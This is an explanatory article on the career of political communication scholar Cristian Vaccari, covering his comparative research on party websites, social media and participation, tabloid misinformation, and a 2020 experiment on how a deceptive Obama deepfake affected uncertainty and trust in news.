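# Cristian Vaccari: career and research in political communication

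## Training in Italy and the study of party websites, to 2013

Cristian Vaccari is an Italian scholar of political communication who holds the Chair in Future Governance, Public Policy, and Technology at the University of Edinburgh. He previously taught at the University of Bologna, Royal Holloway, University of London, and Loughborough University. He is known for comparative research into how parties and citizens use the internet, including *Outside the Bubble* (2021), a book on social media and political participation written with Augusto Valeriani. He is also known for a 2020 experiment with Andrew Chadwick on political deepfakes, recordings in which artificial intelligence makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not.

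Political communication is the study of how politicians, media and citizens exchange political messages, whether in a television debate or a family WhatsApp group, and with what effects. Comparative researchers ask the same question about several countries to see what depends on national institutions, such as the voting system or the ownership of television. If poorer citizens avoid party websites in every country, the reason probably has to do with being poor, but if they do so in only one, it makes sense to look for a reason specific to that country. Vaccari describes his subject on his University of Edinburgh staff page, *Professor Cristian Vaccari*, as the way parties, campaign organisations and citizens engage with one another on digital media and "negotiate meanings, identities, resources, and, ultimately, power".

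### Milan, Bologna and the books in Italian

Vaccari received his doctorate in 2006 from IULM University in Milan, which specialises in languages and communication. He became assistant professor in political communication at Bologna's Faculty of Political Science "Roberto Ruffilli", and while in that post he was also a visitor at the University of Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy. He was in Bologna by 2008, when the university listed him among the participants in an event on the American election between Barack Obama and John McCain. The host was Roberto Grandi, with whom he had already written a textbook.

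In that textbook, *Elementi di comunicazione politica* (2007), Grandi and Vaccari covered both election campaigns and the everyday dealings of public institutions with citizens. They treated campaigning as a set of professional techniques that students can learn. They also examined the Italian elections from 1994 to 2006, during the "Second Republic", when new parties replaced those that had collapsed in the corruption scandals of the early 1990s. In their account, Italy was still moving towards a more participatory kind of political communication, spread over several media. They described a similar change in public administration, from projects that only made services more efficient to projects that gave citizens a part in decisions.

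Grandi and Vaccari returned to the material in *Come si vincono le elezioni* ("How Elections Are Won"), which kept the earlier title as its subtitle. The Bologna bookshop Libreria Coop Ambasciatori launched it with an *Incontro con Roberto Grandi e Cristian Vaccari* (2013). In 2011, Vaccari and Lorenzo Mosca had edited *Nuovi media, nuova politica?* ("New Media, New Politics?"), a collection on online participation and mobilisation. Its subtitle runs from MoveOn, an American progressive group that organises by email and web, to the Five Star Movement, the Italian party that grew out of the comedian Beppe Grillo's blog. Belluati (2012), reviewing the collection, summed up its subject as the impact of new media on information and on the "influence" of public opinion.

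### From American campaigns to French websites

Vaccari's early research was on the United States, though he later warned colleagues against generalising from it. In 2005, a year before finishing his doctorate, he published an Italian article on the internet in the 2004 presidential campaign, *Da mezzo di comunicazione a strumento di partecipazione* ("From Medium of Communication to Instrument of Participation"). He returned to that election in *From the Air to the Ground* (2008), for which he interviewed senior aides to the online campaigns of George W. Bush and John F. Kerry. The title plays on campaign slang, in which the "air war" is broadcast advertising and the "ground game" is knocking on doors and getting supporters to the polls. Vaccari argued that online tools had encouraged offline engagement and so strengthened field operations, in a race where the ground game mattered a great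 deal. The aides expected every part of a campaign organisation to use the internet eventually.

In *Technology is a Commodity* (2009), Vaccari reported that internet professionals from the 2008 election saw technology more as an efficient channel for people's existing motivations and loyalties than as a source of them. They also rejected the choice scholars had often put to campaigns between tight control from headquarters and the anarchic spontaneity of volunteers. They argued that current tools could serve both, and the result was a hybrid way of organising.

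This kind of evidence shows what practitioners believe. People who run a technology usually have reasons to talk it up, so I give some weight to their modesty about enthusiasm. I am less ready to accept the claim about control and spontaneity, since volunteers might describe the same tools differently.

Vaccari raised a comparative question in the title of *Only in America?* (2008), an Italian article on the internet in the American primaries, and pursued it in France. In *Surfing to the Élysée* (2008) he analysed the websites of 12 presidential candidates and 10 national parties during the 2007 French elections. He found a wider gap between large and small parties than most similar studies had found elsewhere, although many people had hoped that the internet's low cost would let small parties compete with large ones. Despite the media excitement, French online campaigning was still at an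 intermediate stage, especially in the tools it gave citizens for taking part. Conservatives and progressives also campaigned differently online. A study of 22 websites in one country's elections cannot establish why the gap was so wide. The electoral system, party budgets and the habits of French politicians are all possible explanations, and only a study of several countries could begin to separate them.

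The clearest examples of the influence of national circumstances came from Italy. In *Election Campaigning and the New Media* (2009), a chapter on the campaigns of 2004 and 2005, Grandi and Vaccari observed that electioneering in other Western countries had changed largely because broadcasting was declining and new channels were multiplying. In Italy broadcast television remained central, almost unchallenged, and parties modernised their campaigns around it. In *Online participation in Italy* (2012), Vaccari reported that citizens on the left were more likely than others to take part in politics online. He attributed this to the centre-right coalition's dominance of television, which may have pushed progressive voters to look elsewhere for information and ways to get involved. If that is correct, the link between being on the left and being active online results from conditions in Italian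 television, and there is no reason to expect it in a country where television news serves the left well.

Many Italian news organisations had long taken sides in political battles, a pattern that scholars call political parallelism. In *The News Media as Networked Political Actors* (2012), Vaccari examined online campaigns in which prominent Italian outlets asked their audiences to take part, and treated this participation as a political resource for the outlets. Such campaigns would fit poorly with an American model of the press, which holds neutrality as an ideal.

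### The case against an American model

Vaccari's *Digital Politics in Western Democracies* (2013) extended the comparison to seven countries between 2006 and 2010: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Italy, France, Spain and Germany. It covered both supply (what parties and candidates offered on their websites) and demand (which citizens went online for campaign information). The publisher presented it as the first large-scale comparative work to treat both. Loughborough University later called it his first book, although he had published an Italian textbook six years earlier.

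Political communication scholars had debated "Americanisation" for some time. Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini's chapter in a volume on comparing political communication, edited by Esser and Pfetsch (2004), discusses Americanisation, globalisation and secularisation as ways of understanding why media systems converge. The word can mean that campaigns everywhere are coming to look American. Vaccari rejected this claim for the web, arguing that each country's constraints and opportunities lead to a different digital politics. The word can also describe researchers' habit of drawing theories from American cases and applying them everywhere, a mistake they could make even if campaigns were not converging.

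In a review of *Digital Politics in Western Democracies* for the journal *West European Politics*, Jonathan Bright (2014) of the University of Oxford gave an example of the researchers' habit, the common assumption that electoral defeat drives parties to innovate. The idea is plausible where the winner takes everything. A party that loses the American presidency loses the whole executive branch, and has four years and a strong incentive to try something new. Under proportional representation, a party that loses votes keeps a share of the seats and may even enter a coalition government, so defeat matters less. The theory may therefore apply much less well in Germany or Spain than in the United States.

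### What parties offered

To study supply, Vaccari surveyed more than 600 party and candidate websites. He tried to explain why some were more developed and complex than others, chiefly with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant. The possible explanations included a party's economic resources, whether it was in office, and the country's level of technological development.

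Economic resources were the only factor with major explanatory power, and even their effect was small. According to Bright, a difference of $20 million between parties accounted for one extra feature on a website. At that rate, money could hardly explain a wide gap between large and small parties like the one Vaccari had found in France, unless their budgets were very far apart. Something else must have mattered, perhaps the skill of the staff or the interest of the leadership, which are harder to measure across seven countries than a budget.

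Being out of office made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the theory that defeat generally drives innovation. The theory could still be right about the United States, because an effect in one country may not show up in an estimate that pools seven.

National technological development was also insignificant. That result deserves less weight than the number of websites suggests, because all parties in a country share the same level of technology, which leaves only seven countries to compare.

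### Who went looking

On the demand side, Vaccari combined various national polls to see how far citizens sought political information online. Gender and education were the most consistent predictors across the seven countries. He worried that "political equality is thus threatened by patterns of internet adoption and use". People with more schooling already tend to participate more in politics, so if they also use online information more, the internet may widen the gap in participation.

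Income mattered in only two of the book's seven countries, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is perhaps the best argument for the book's method. English-speaking scholars often studied just those two countries, and a researcher who did so might reasonably have concluded that income mattered in digital politics generally.

Bright reports that "reformist" voters were more represented online in the Anglo-Saxon countries and "protest" voters in the Mediterranean ones. Vaccari's earlier work on Italy suggests a possible reason, which is that voters who feel shut out of television have a motive to go elsewhere, but the polls alone cannot confirm it. Separate national surveys are also hard to compare, since a difference between two countries may come from the voters or from how the pollsters asked their questions.

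Vaccari concluded that few explanations of political engagement hold across countries, and that the same variable will have different effects in different contexts. The evidence on income supports him well. It is harder to show that national context explains why the effects differ. The seven countries differ in their electoral systems, media, party funding and much else, so a reader can nearly always find some national feature that fits a result after the fact. The book's evidence that supposedly general rules fail is stronger than its case for what should replace them.

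### Reception

Bright reviewed the book favourably, placing it at the forefront of a new phase in research on the internet and politics. Scholars were giving up grand predictions about the fate of democracy and trying to explain why the changes that had already happened varied. He called the critique of Americanisation "strong and convincing", and welcomed a comparative perspective in a literature that Anglo-American academics had dominated. But he thought the explanatory results on websites "somewhat modest", and was more interested in the variables that did not matter than in the one that did. The University of Bologna's record of the book shows 125 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

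One limit Bright named was that Vaccari, by concentrating on parties, left out less official forums where innovation might occur, as Vaccari acknowledged. This omission matters in Italy, where the Five Star Movement began around a blog. But Bright thought the narrow focus made the comparison between countries simpler and stronger. A party website is recognisably the same kind of thing in Australia and in Spain, which is much less true of blogs and protest networks.

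The other limit was that the data stop in 2010, slightly too early to capture the mass use of social media, and Bright wondered what difference it would have made. Citizens in the study had to seek out a party's website, whereas on Facebook or Twitter people could come across politics in a friend's post without looking for it. When the book appeared, Vaccari was still an assistant professor at Bologna and had also become a lecturer at Royal Holloway.

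## Royal Holloway and the study of social media and participation, 2013 to 2022

Vaccari became Reader in Politics at Royal Holloway, a British rank just below professor, and associate professor of political science at Bologna, holding both posts at once. From 2013 to 2016 he led a project on how citizens and politicians used social media in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The Italian Ministry of Education funded it with more than €900,000, according to SMaPP Global's *Cristian Vaccari Bio*, a profile on a New York University research group's website. The money paid for a single questionnaire for several countries, which *Digital Politics in Western Democracies* had lacked. It also let him study people who never looked for a party website.

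Vaccari's main collaborator was Augusto Valeriani, a media sociologist at Bologna who had written a book about Twitter. They also worked with Pablo Barberá, Richard Bonneau, John T. Jost, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua A. Tucker of New York University. In *Political Expression and Action on Social Media*, Vaccari, Valeriani and colleagues (2015) addressed a dispute among scholars over whether easy political acts, such as posting an opinion, lead people to more demanding activity or replace it. They surveyed Italians who had discussed the 2013 election on Twitter and found that those who expressed themselves more on social media were also more likely to do more demanding things online, such as campaigning for a party. But people who tweet about an election are probably quite interested in politics already, so Vaccari and Valeriani needed a sample of ordinary internet users to learn about everyone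 else.

### Coming across politics by accident

Political participation is action meant to influence policies, the choice of officials or other citizens' political behaviour. Many early scholars of the internet expected it to make participation more unequal, because people who liked politics would find more of it online while others would find something else to do. The political scientist Markus Prior had argued that cable television worked this way in the United States. When there were few channels, people who just wanted to watch television often saw the news, but more channels let them avoid it.

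Social media might bring back some of these unplanned encounters, through friends' posts. Scholars use the term "accidental exposure" for coming across political news on social media while there for another reason. In *Accidental exposure to politics on social media as online participation equalizer*, Valeriani and Vaccari (2016) tested its link with participation in the project's three countries. In the weeks after the European Parliament elections of May 2014, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,750 internet users aged 16 to 74 in each country. Respondents said how often they had such encounters and which of six political activities they had carried out in the past year, from signing an online petition to emailing someone to win a vote for a party. A third of Italians came across political news by accident often or very often, as did 27.7% of Britons and 16.6% of Germans.

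The analysis used Poisson regression, a model for counts, in this case the number of activities a person had done. In simplified form, the main result was:

log(expected activities) = constant + 1.14 × exposure + 1.07 × interest − 0.64 × exposure × interest + controls

Exposure and interest in politics each run over a range of one point, centred on the average. The controls include age, education, trust in parties and use of various sources of political news. People with more accidental exposure did more online, and so did people with more interest. The negative term means that accidental exposure made less proportional difference to people who were already interested. Valeriani and Vaccari worked out the expected number of activities for a hypothetical British centrist, taking "low" and "high" as one standard deviation below and above the average:

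| Interest in politics | Low accidental exposure | High accidental exposure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.41 | 0.88 | 113% |
| High | 0.88 | 1.50 | 71% |

With frequent accidental exposure, a person with little interest would do as much online as a very interested person who had little exposure, which is why the title has the word "equalizer". The word is right only about proportions, and even there the equalizing is fairly modest. Between low and high exposure, the ratio of the interested person's activities to the uninterested person's fell from about 2.1 to 1.7, but the absolute gap grew from 0.47 activities to 0.62. If the worry is that politicians hear mostly from enthusiasts, the smaller ratio is good news, because it means that the uninterested supply a larger share of the petitions and emails.

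By contrast, an earlier American study by Kim, Chen and Gil de Zúñiga had found that accidental exposure was associated with a larger increase in participation among people who used the internet for news than among those who used it for entertainment. The study had combined social media with seven other online channels and had not controlled for interest in politics. Valeriani and Vaccari could not tell whether the results differed because of these choices or because the studies covered different countries.

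### *Outside the Bubble*

Vaccari and Valeriani planned *Outside the Bubble* (2021), their book on the subject, in a University of London library on 23 June 2016, the day of the Brexit referendum. Over the following months, with Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, public opinion about social media turned from hopeful to hostile. They remark in the book that they would have been expected to write a fairytale before that day and a tragedy afterwards.

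The book draws on surveys of about 16,500 internet users that they ran after elections between 2015 and 2018. They added the United States, France, Spain, Poland, Greece and Denmark to the three countries of the earlier project. Vaccari left Royal Holloway for Loughborough with Andrew Chadwick in August 2017, according to O'Loughlin in *Stay up to date*, a page of their former Royal Holloway unit. Loughborough University dates Vaccari's arrival to January 2018.

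The book's title comes from two popular ideas about social media. In an echo chamber, people see mostly views they share because they have chosen whom to follow and what to read. In a filter bubble, a platform's algorithms select those views for them. Vaccari and Valeriani thought that both ideas owed much to what they call the "affordances-as-destiny" fallacy. An affordance is something a technology allows its users to do, and the fallacy is to assume that they will do it. For example, Facebook allows people to unfollow a relative who posts about immigration. Some do, but others never get round to it, or like the relative's other posts. Researchers can avoid the fallacy by asking people what they actually see.

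Second, they criticized the "one-effect-fits-all" fallacy, the assumption that political content affects everyone in roughly the same way. A reminder of an approaching election may be the only one an uninterested 20-year-old sees that week, while a party member has already seen a dozen. Averaging the reminder's effects on the two would hide the difference.

The "contextual vacuum" fallacy is the assumption that because the same platforms operate everywhere, their political effects will be the same everywhere. An appeal to vote for a party, for instance, may lead to greater involvement where parties have strong organisations for new recruits to join. Vaccari had criticised research on party websites on similar grounds.

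### What people saw

The surveys measured three experiences: seeing political content one agrees or disagrees with, coming across political news by accident, and receiving messages urging people to vote for a party or candidate. Vaccari and Valeriani call the last of these electoral mobilisation.

The book's findings on agreement counted against the idea of the echo chamber. *Political participation in the digital technology era*, a symposium on the book (Borge, Boulianne and colleagues, 2022), reports that about 51% of social media users said they saw a balance of agreeable and disagreeable content, and 30.6% said they saw mostly content they disagreed with. People also met disagreement more often on social media than in face-to-face conversation. Darren Lilleker of Bournemouth University, who reviewed the book, notes that only 15% saw one-sided supportive content online, compared with 32%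 offline. He adds that the minority who built echo chambers online were the most politically active users.

Borge reports that 46% of users often or always came across political news when they had gone on social media for something else. This accidental exposure was more common among young people, women, the unemployed and people uninterested in politics. About a third of respondents recalled messages urging them to vote for someone.

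### Who took part

To measure participation, Vaccari and Valeriani counted six activities: giving money to a party or campaign, attending meetings and rallies, handing out leaflets, contacting a politician, signing petitions, and trying to persuade someone how to vote. Most of these can happen online or in person. All three experiences were associated with more participation, most strongly mobilisation, followed by supportive content and then accidental exposure. Vaccari and Valeriani compare the effects to a "light but steady breeze" rather than a gust of wind.

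The gains were larger among people who were less interested in politics or paid less attention to campaigns. Vaccari and Valeriani conclude that social media can narrow, or even close, the gap in participation between more and less interested people. They found no extra gain among people with extreme views or those who had voted for populists. This counts against one common explanation of 2016, that social media had especially mobilized populist supporters.

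Their finding about equality applies to interest in politics but not to social class. Poorer and unemployed people were more likely to meet political news by accident, but mobilisation messages, which had the strongest link to participation, more often reached groups that already had social advantages (men, the better educated and people with jobs). Vaccari and Valeriani did not test whether the effects of these experiences varied with income or education, and they acknowledge that social media may be making such inequalities worse.

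National institutions mattered less than Vaccari and Valeriani had expected. Seeing supportive content was more strongly linked to participation in majoritarian systems, where the winner takes the seat, than in proportional ones. Mobilisation was more strongly linked to participation where politics centres on parties than where it centres on candidates. The type of media system made no detectable difference to the link between accidental exposure and participation. Vaccari and Valeriani speculate that in majoritarian countries a small group of users who see mostly agreeable content could become more active and more radical, and pull their parties away from the centre. This is an important qualification to their good news about echo chambers, because most people could be seeing a healthy mixture of views while the people who choose the candidates are not.

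### Does exposure cause participation?

Surveys that question each person once cannot settle this. Politically active people tend to have active friends, whose posts they see without looking for them, and parties have good reason to contact people who are likely to respond. Participation may therefore lead to exposure as well as result from it. Vaccari and Valeriani write that their research design "does not warrant strong causal statements".

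A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it gives a better idea of what came first. One such study of 559 people, *Does incidental exposure on Social Media equalize or reinforce participatory gaps?* (2019), challenged the equalising claim. Accidental exposure increased low-effort digital participation regardless of political interest, and its effect on high-effort digital participation was negative among people with little interest. The sample was much smaller than Vaccari and Valeriani's, but the design was better suited to the question. The 2016 index had mixed easy and demanding acts, and its most common item by far was signing a petition, so easy acts may account for much of the equalising in that paper. This explanation fits the book less well, because there the three experiences were not more strongly linked to easy or digital activities than to others.

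More recent work suggests that it matters what people do with the news they stumble on. Matthes, Zoizner and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between incidental news exposure and political participation*, surveyed more than 28,000 people in 17 countries and separated scanning such news from thinking about it. People who thought about it participated more, both on social media and offline. Scanning alone was associated with less participation on social media, and with more offline participation only in the healthiest democracies. These are again associations, but they make it hard to argue that accidental exposure is good for participation in general. The 2016 question measured only how often people came across political news, so it did not distinguish people who scrolled past a headline from those who stopped to read the article.

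A related hope was that platforms would reduce differences in what people know about politics. In *News “Attraction” and Digital Inequalities*, Barnidge, Diehl and Lane (2025) write that research on accidental exposure challenges this hope, and that scholars have turned to explaining why gaps in information persist or widen.

### The 2022 symposium

*Outside the Bubble* won the 2022 Best Book Award from the American Political Science Association's Information Technology & Politics section, which Vaccari had earlier chaired, according to his profile at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. That same year, the *Italian Political Science Review* published a symposium on the book, with assessments by three scholars and a reply from Vaccari and Valeriani. All three scholars praised the book but also raised objections.

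Rosa Borge, of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, questioned how much surveys can reveal about echo chambers. Borge had co-written a systematic review which found that studies relying on people's own reports tend to underestimate polarisation and miss echo chambers. People may overstate how much disagreement they meet because infuriating posts are more memorable than agreeable ones. Vaccari and Valeriani argue in the book's online appendix that surveys cover life offline as well as online, allow the same measures in every country, and include people who read without posting and so leave no visible trace. These are good reasons to use surveys to study participation, but they do much less to support the 51% figure, which would be more convincing with records of what people's feeds contained.

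Shelley Boulianne, of MacEwan University in Canada, could not find an explanation for the differences between countries. Greeks came across political news by accident more often than Americans did, and Germans, Britons and the French much less often. Germans were the least likely to receive mobilisation messages. The book's theory relies on electoral rules, party organisation and media systems, and Boulianne did not see how these produced such a pattern. Passing events such as protests or a second election might explain more, and so might the popularity of each platform. Only 52% of Germans used Facebook, for example, and Facebook users were more likely to receive mobilisation messages. Vaccari had met the same difficulty in his 2013 book, which compared seven countries, and nine are still too few to rule out many explanations.

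Boulianne also thought the book neglected differences between platforms. Using Facebook and YouTube, but not Twitter and Instagram, was associated with more accidental exposure. In their rejoinder, Vaccari and Valeriani largely conceded both points, and agreed that a platform's popularity could be a feature of national context. They also warned that findings about a platform such as Facebook may go out of date as the platform changes. TikTok, which did not exist when they began collecting data, uses an algorithm to choose most of what people see, so nearly all exposure there is accidental, and its success had led other platforms to copy it. Vaccari returned to the automation of platforms in a 2026 lecture on what he calls auto-media.

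Boulianne also objected that most of the six activities belong to election campaigns, which take place every four or five years. Vaccari and Valeriani agreed that future studies should cover more activities, but they did not want to count every political act online as participation. If reading and sharing political posts count, a study may find a link between social media use and participation only because both measures include the same behavior.

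James Dennis, of the University of Portsmouth, raised the issue of the quality of participation. Dennis divides past research into three waves: early arguments about whether social media would bring revolution, then evidence that they help people take part, and, after 2016, concern about participation that harms democracy, such as abuse of politicians. Dennis hopes the book will inspire a fourth wave of research, into what participation is like for marginalised people. Dennis had been studying young people in England who called themselves politically disengaged, yet made and shared political material on private Instagram accounts. Most of what they did would fall outside the book's six activities.

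Other reviewers had related doubts. Lilleker asked whether one-sided content that people encounter by accident might draw them into anti-democratic activity, and Sousa (2023) asked whether more participation is worth having in itself. Vaccari and Valeriani had partly anticipated the question in the book, arguing that equality is one component of the quality of participation, so bringing in people who are usually absent improves it. This is reasonable up to a point, but involving a wider range of people does not improve a campaign of lies.

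At the end of the rejoinder, Vaccari and Valeriani write that researchers must say what a healthy democracy is and what it needs before they can say whether social media help or hurt it. They think political communication research has relied too long on a procedural idea of democracy, which is of limited help in understanding movements about race, sexual harassment or climate change. They also ask for finer measures that would separate accurate from inaccurate supportive content, and civil from uncivil appeals for votes.

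This need not conflict with the book, in which Vaccari and Valeriani cited Max Weber's principle that social scientists should keep their values out of their research as far as possible. They refused to decide whether persuading someone to vote for Hillary Clinton was better participation than persuading someone to vote for Donald Trump. But a researcher can check whether a leaflet is accurate without judging the party that printed it. The harder problem is a practical one, which Vaccari and Valeriani acknowledge. People who spread falsehoods or abuse are reluctant to admit it in a survey, and the worst offenders do not think they are doing anything wrong.

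## Loughborough and the deepfake experiment, 2018 to 2020

Vaccari joined Loughborough University as a Reader through Excellence100, a campaign to recruit up to 100 outstanding academics. By October 2019 he was a professor and co-director of the university's Centre for Research in Communication and Culture, as he told the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2019). He later served as the centre's director, according to the University of Edinburgh.

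His main collaborator in these years was Andrew Chadwick, who wrote *The Hybrid Media System*, a book on how older and newer media depend on each other. They had already studied "dual screening" together, which means watching a political broadcast while following the conversation about it on social media.

At Loughborough, Chadwick led the Online Civic Culture Centre, which studied misinformation, hate speech and other ways social media can damage democratic life. It began as a doctoral training centre with ten supervisors and a £300,000 award from the university, according to Loughborough University's *Improving the Health of Our Online Civic Culture*. The centre's work ran from February 2018 to February 2025, according to its page of the same name. Vaccari took part mainly as a co-author. Loughborough University's *Publications for Cristian Vaccari* includes reports he wrote with Chadwick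 and work with two of the centre's doctoral students, Rachel Armitage and Andrew Ross. The deepfake experiment depended on a survey panel that the polling company Opinium let the centre use free of charge.

### From tabloids to deepfakes

False or misleading information is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive, and misinformation when they pass it on in good faith. The same fabricated quotation can be disinformation when the person who invented it spreads it and misinformation when an uncle who believes it forwards it to the family.

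Vaccari and Chadwick seem, from their publications, to have come to deepfakes through research on more ordinary falsehoods. In 2018 Vaccari co-wrote, with seven others, a review of research on social media, polarisation and disinformation. That year he also published a study of British tabloids with Chadwick and Ben O'Loughlin of Royal Holloway. In *New Article*, a blog post about the study, Chadwick writes that it was inspired partly by the puzzle of why the United Kingdom did not seem to have fake news "factories", websites that invented stories for advertising money, when the United States did.

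In *Do Tabloids Poison the Well of Social Media?*, Chadwick, Vaccari and O'Loughlin proposed that British users had less need of them because popular newspapers already supplied plenty of exaggerated stories. Their opening example came from Remembrance Sunday in 2016. The *Sun* and the *Daily Mail* published photographs in which the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, seemed to dance on his way to the national ceremony for the war dead. In fact, he was walking and talking with a 92-year-old veteran, whom the picture editors had cropped out.

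Chadwick and colleagues collected 641 political articles that five tabloids published online during one week of the 2017 election campaign, and found the Twitter users who had linked to them. They invited these users to take a survey, along with people who followed a tabloid's account but had not shared the articles. Only 3.6% completed it, and 1,313 respondents remained after an attention check. The survey asked whether they had shared exaggerated or invented news in the past month, and whether they had known it at the time. The researchers then compared the answers with the links that respondents had tweeted.

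About two-thirds (67.7%) admitted to sharing news that was exaggerated or made up, and 8.9% had thought a story was made up when they shared it. People who tweeted more tabloid stories were more likely to admit to such sharing. No other type of news, including stories from the Russian state broadcaster RT, had a significant link with it. People who shared news to entertain, please or upset others were also more likely to share falsehoods. Less predictably, people who wanted a debate were too.

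Users did not reliably challenge one another for sharing false news. An average respondent who knowingly shared invented news had a 52% chance of being challenged, compared with 23% for one who had believed the story and later found out it was made up. Challenges were more common among people who discussed politics with those they disagreed with. This is one practical reason to care about the mixture of views that Vaccari and Valeriani measured in *Outside the Bubble*.

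The link with tabloids was fairly weak. Chadwick and colleagues estimated that an average person who shared one tabloid story in 47 days had a 62% chance of reporting some problematic sharing, and that sharing one a day would raise this to 72%. They also did not show that the tabloid stories were the false ones, since respondents could have been thinking of anything they had posted on any platform. The article describes tabloids as "enabling" the behaviour, which a correlation cannot establish. Vaccari was more careful before the House of Lords committee in 2019, where he spoke of "an affinity" between tabloids and the sharing of misinformation.

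In 2019, Chadwick and Vaccari published *News sharing on UK social media*, a report on misinformation, disinformation and correction. They cited it a year later to support one of their main worries about deepfakes, that people who expect little online to be true may feel less responsible for what they share.

The tabloid study and the deepfake experiment also both involve deceiving people by removing the part that explains the rest. The editors who cropped the Corbyn photographs did this to their readers. Vaccari and Chadwick began their deepfake article with a similar case from India, where a video of a child's kidnapping spread on WhatsApp in April 2018 and set off mob violence that killed at least nine people. The video came from a Pakistani public education film about child abduction, and someone had cut the ending, in which one of the "kidnappers" holds up a sign telling viewers to look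 after their children. For their experiment, Vaccari and Chadwick cut an educational deepfake in much the same way.

### The Obama video

The usual technique for making deepfakes at the time was a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake images, the other learns to distinguish them from real footage, and each improves in response to the other. Politicians are convenient subjects because so much footage of them is freely available.

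The word "deepfake" goes back to a Reddit user in 2017, and its meaning still varies, as AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) explains. The Oxford English Dictionary mentions that deepfakes are often used maliciously, whereas Merriam-Webster does not. The European Union's AI Act also covers fake places and events. Defining deepfakes by intent is particularly awkward for the video in this experiment, because its makers wanted to warn people about deepfakes.

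In April 2018, BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to sit in the Oval Office and call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". The screen then splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele imitating Obama's voice. The production team had transferred Peele's facial movements to Obama's face.

Vaccari and Chadwick had several reasons to expect that viewers would believe the video if they never saw Peele. In *New article*, a post about the experiment, Chadwick (2020) notes that people take in images more directly than text and tend to treat them as closer to reality. A familiar face can also make a message more believable. In a press summary, now on the Good Authority website, Vaccari and Chadwick mention a study in which people identified fakes about half the time, no better than chance.

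### How the experiment worked

The 2,005 participants were British members of Opinium's online panel. They first answered questions about themselves, their politics and their use of social media, including how much they trusted the news they saw there. Vaccari and Chadwick then randomly assigned each of them to one of three versions of the video:

- a 4-second clip containing only the insult;
- a 26-second clip that runs from the start of the video to the insult, without showing Peele;
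- the full video of 1 minute 10 seconds, in which Peele appears and explains the trick.

Afterwards everyone answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Vaccari and Chadwick counted "Yes" as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty.

Pollsters often throw away "don't know" answers as missing data. Vaccari and Chadwick kept them because the question was about a fact. On a matter of opinion, such as whether to raise taxes, "I don't know" may reflect conflicting views that more information would not resolve. A person who does not know whether Obama said something lacks information, and would stop being uncertain if they got it. People also find it easier to say "I don't know" than to admit confusion, so embarrassment should distort this answer less than it would distort answers to a direct question about feeling unsure.

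| Version | Yes (deceived) | No | I don't know (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| Full video | 16.9% | 55.6% | 27.5% |

The two deceptive clips did not deceive more people than the full video did. The small differences in the "Yes" column could easily be due to chance. But the clips left more people uncertain, about 36% on average compared with 27.5%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

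The strangest result is that 16.9% of the people who had just seen Peele demonstrate the trick still answered that Obama had called Trump a dipshit. Some may have paid little attention. Others may not have been fooled by the video but answered "Yes" because they assumed that Obama had said it in private at some point, which the word "ever" in the question allows.

The experiment had no control group that watched something unrelated, so it is impossible to know how many people would have answered "Yes" or "I don't know" if they had never seen the video. This also makes the result on uncertainty harder to interpret. The deceptive clips may have made people unsure, or many people may already have been unsure what Obama had ever said about Trump, and Peele's explanation may have settled the question for some of them. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledged that they had no control group, and they also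 credited the educational video with reducing uncertainty.

### From uncertainty to distrust

Vaccari and Chadwick also asked participants how much they trusted the political news they saw on social media, on a four-point scale from "Not at all" to "A great deal". They expected the deceptive clips to lower trust by making people uncertain. To test this, they used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

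Participants who saw a deceptive clip were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be uncertain than those who saw the full video, which is 0.085 as a proportion. Uncertain participants scored 0.175 points lower on trust than the others, after allowing for how much they had trusted such news before the video. Multiplying the two numbers gives the effect on trust that runs through uncertainty:

0.085 × −0.175 ≈ −0.015

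The effect was statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −0.026 to −0.007). Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deceptive deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media by making people uncertain.

But the videos could also affect trust in other ways. Vaccari and Chadwick estimated this direct effect at 0.005, which was not significant. The total is therefore:

−0.015 + 0.005 = −0.010

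Average trust in news on social media differed very little between the groups after the video. It was 0.673 among people who saw the 4-second deceptive clip, 0.711 among those who saw the 26-second deceptive clip, and 0.707 among those who saw the full video, in which Peele explains the deception. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a somewhat larger effect, but it provides little evidence of one.

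One of the two numbers in the multiplication is also better supported than the other. The experiment randomly assigned people to videos, so the 0.085 is good evidence that the version they watched affected their uncertainty. It did not randomly assign uncertainty, so those who answered "I don't know" may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their trust. For example, the video may have made some people suspicious of everything online, and that suspicion could have produced both the "I don't know" and the lower trust.

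Vaccari and Chadwick dealt with part of this problem by measuring trust beforehand. It had no significant relationship with later uncertainty, so they could rule out that distrustful people were simply more likely to be unsure. They also knew that methodologists had warned against this kind of analysis, and replied that the videos had affected uncertainty but not average trust. That may help to defend the method, but it weakens the claim that deepfakes reduce trust.

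### What the authors feared and hoped

Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledged other limits to the experiment. Obama is known for his composure, so a subtler fake might have deceived more people. The 26-second clip begins with a warning that "our enemies" can make anyone appear to say anything. Participants watched it alone, in a survey, without friends' comments or rival posts that might have promoted or debunked it. The technology has also advanced since 2018, when BuzzFeed needed a gifted impressionist to provide the voice.

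In the press summary, they describe a "damaging attitudinal spiral" in which fabricated content makes people uncertain, uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. The experiment covered only the steps from the video to uncertainty and from uncertainty to distrust. The later steps are a reasonable worry that they had not yet tested. In the journal article, they added that dishonest politicians might benefit, because those caught lying could claim that nothing can be proved any more.

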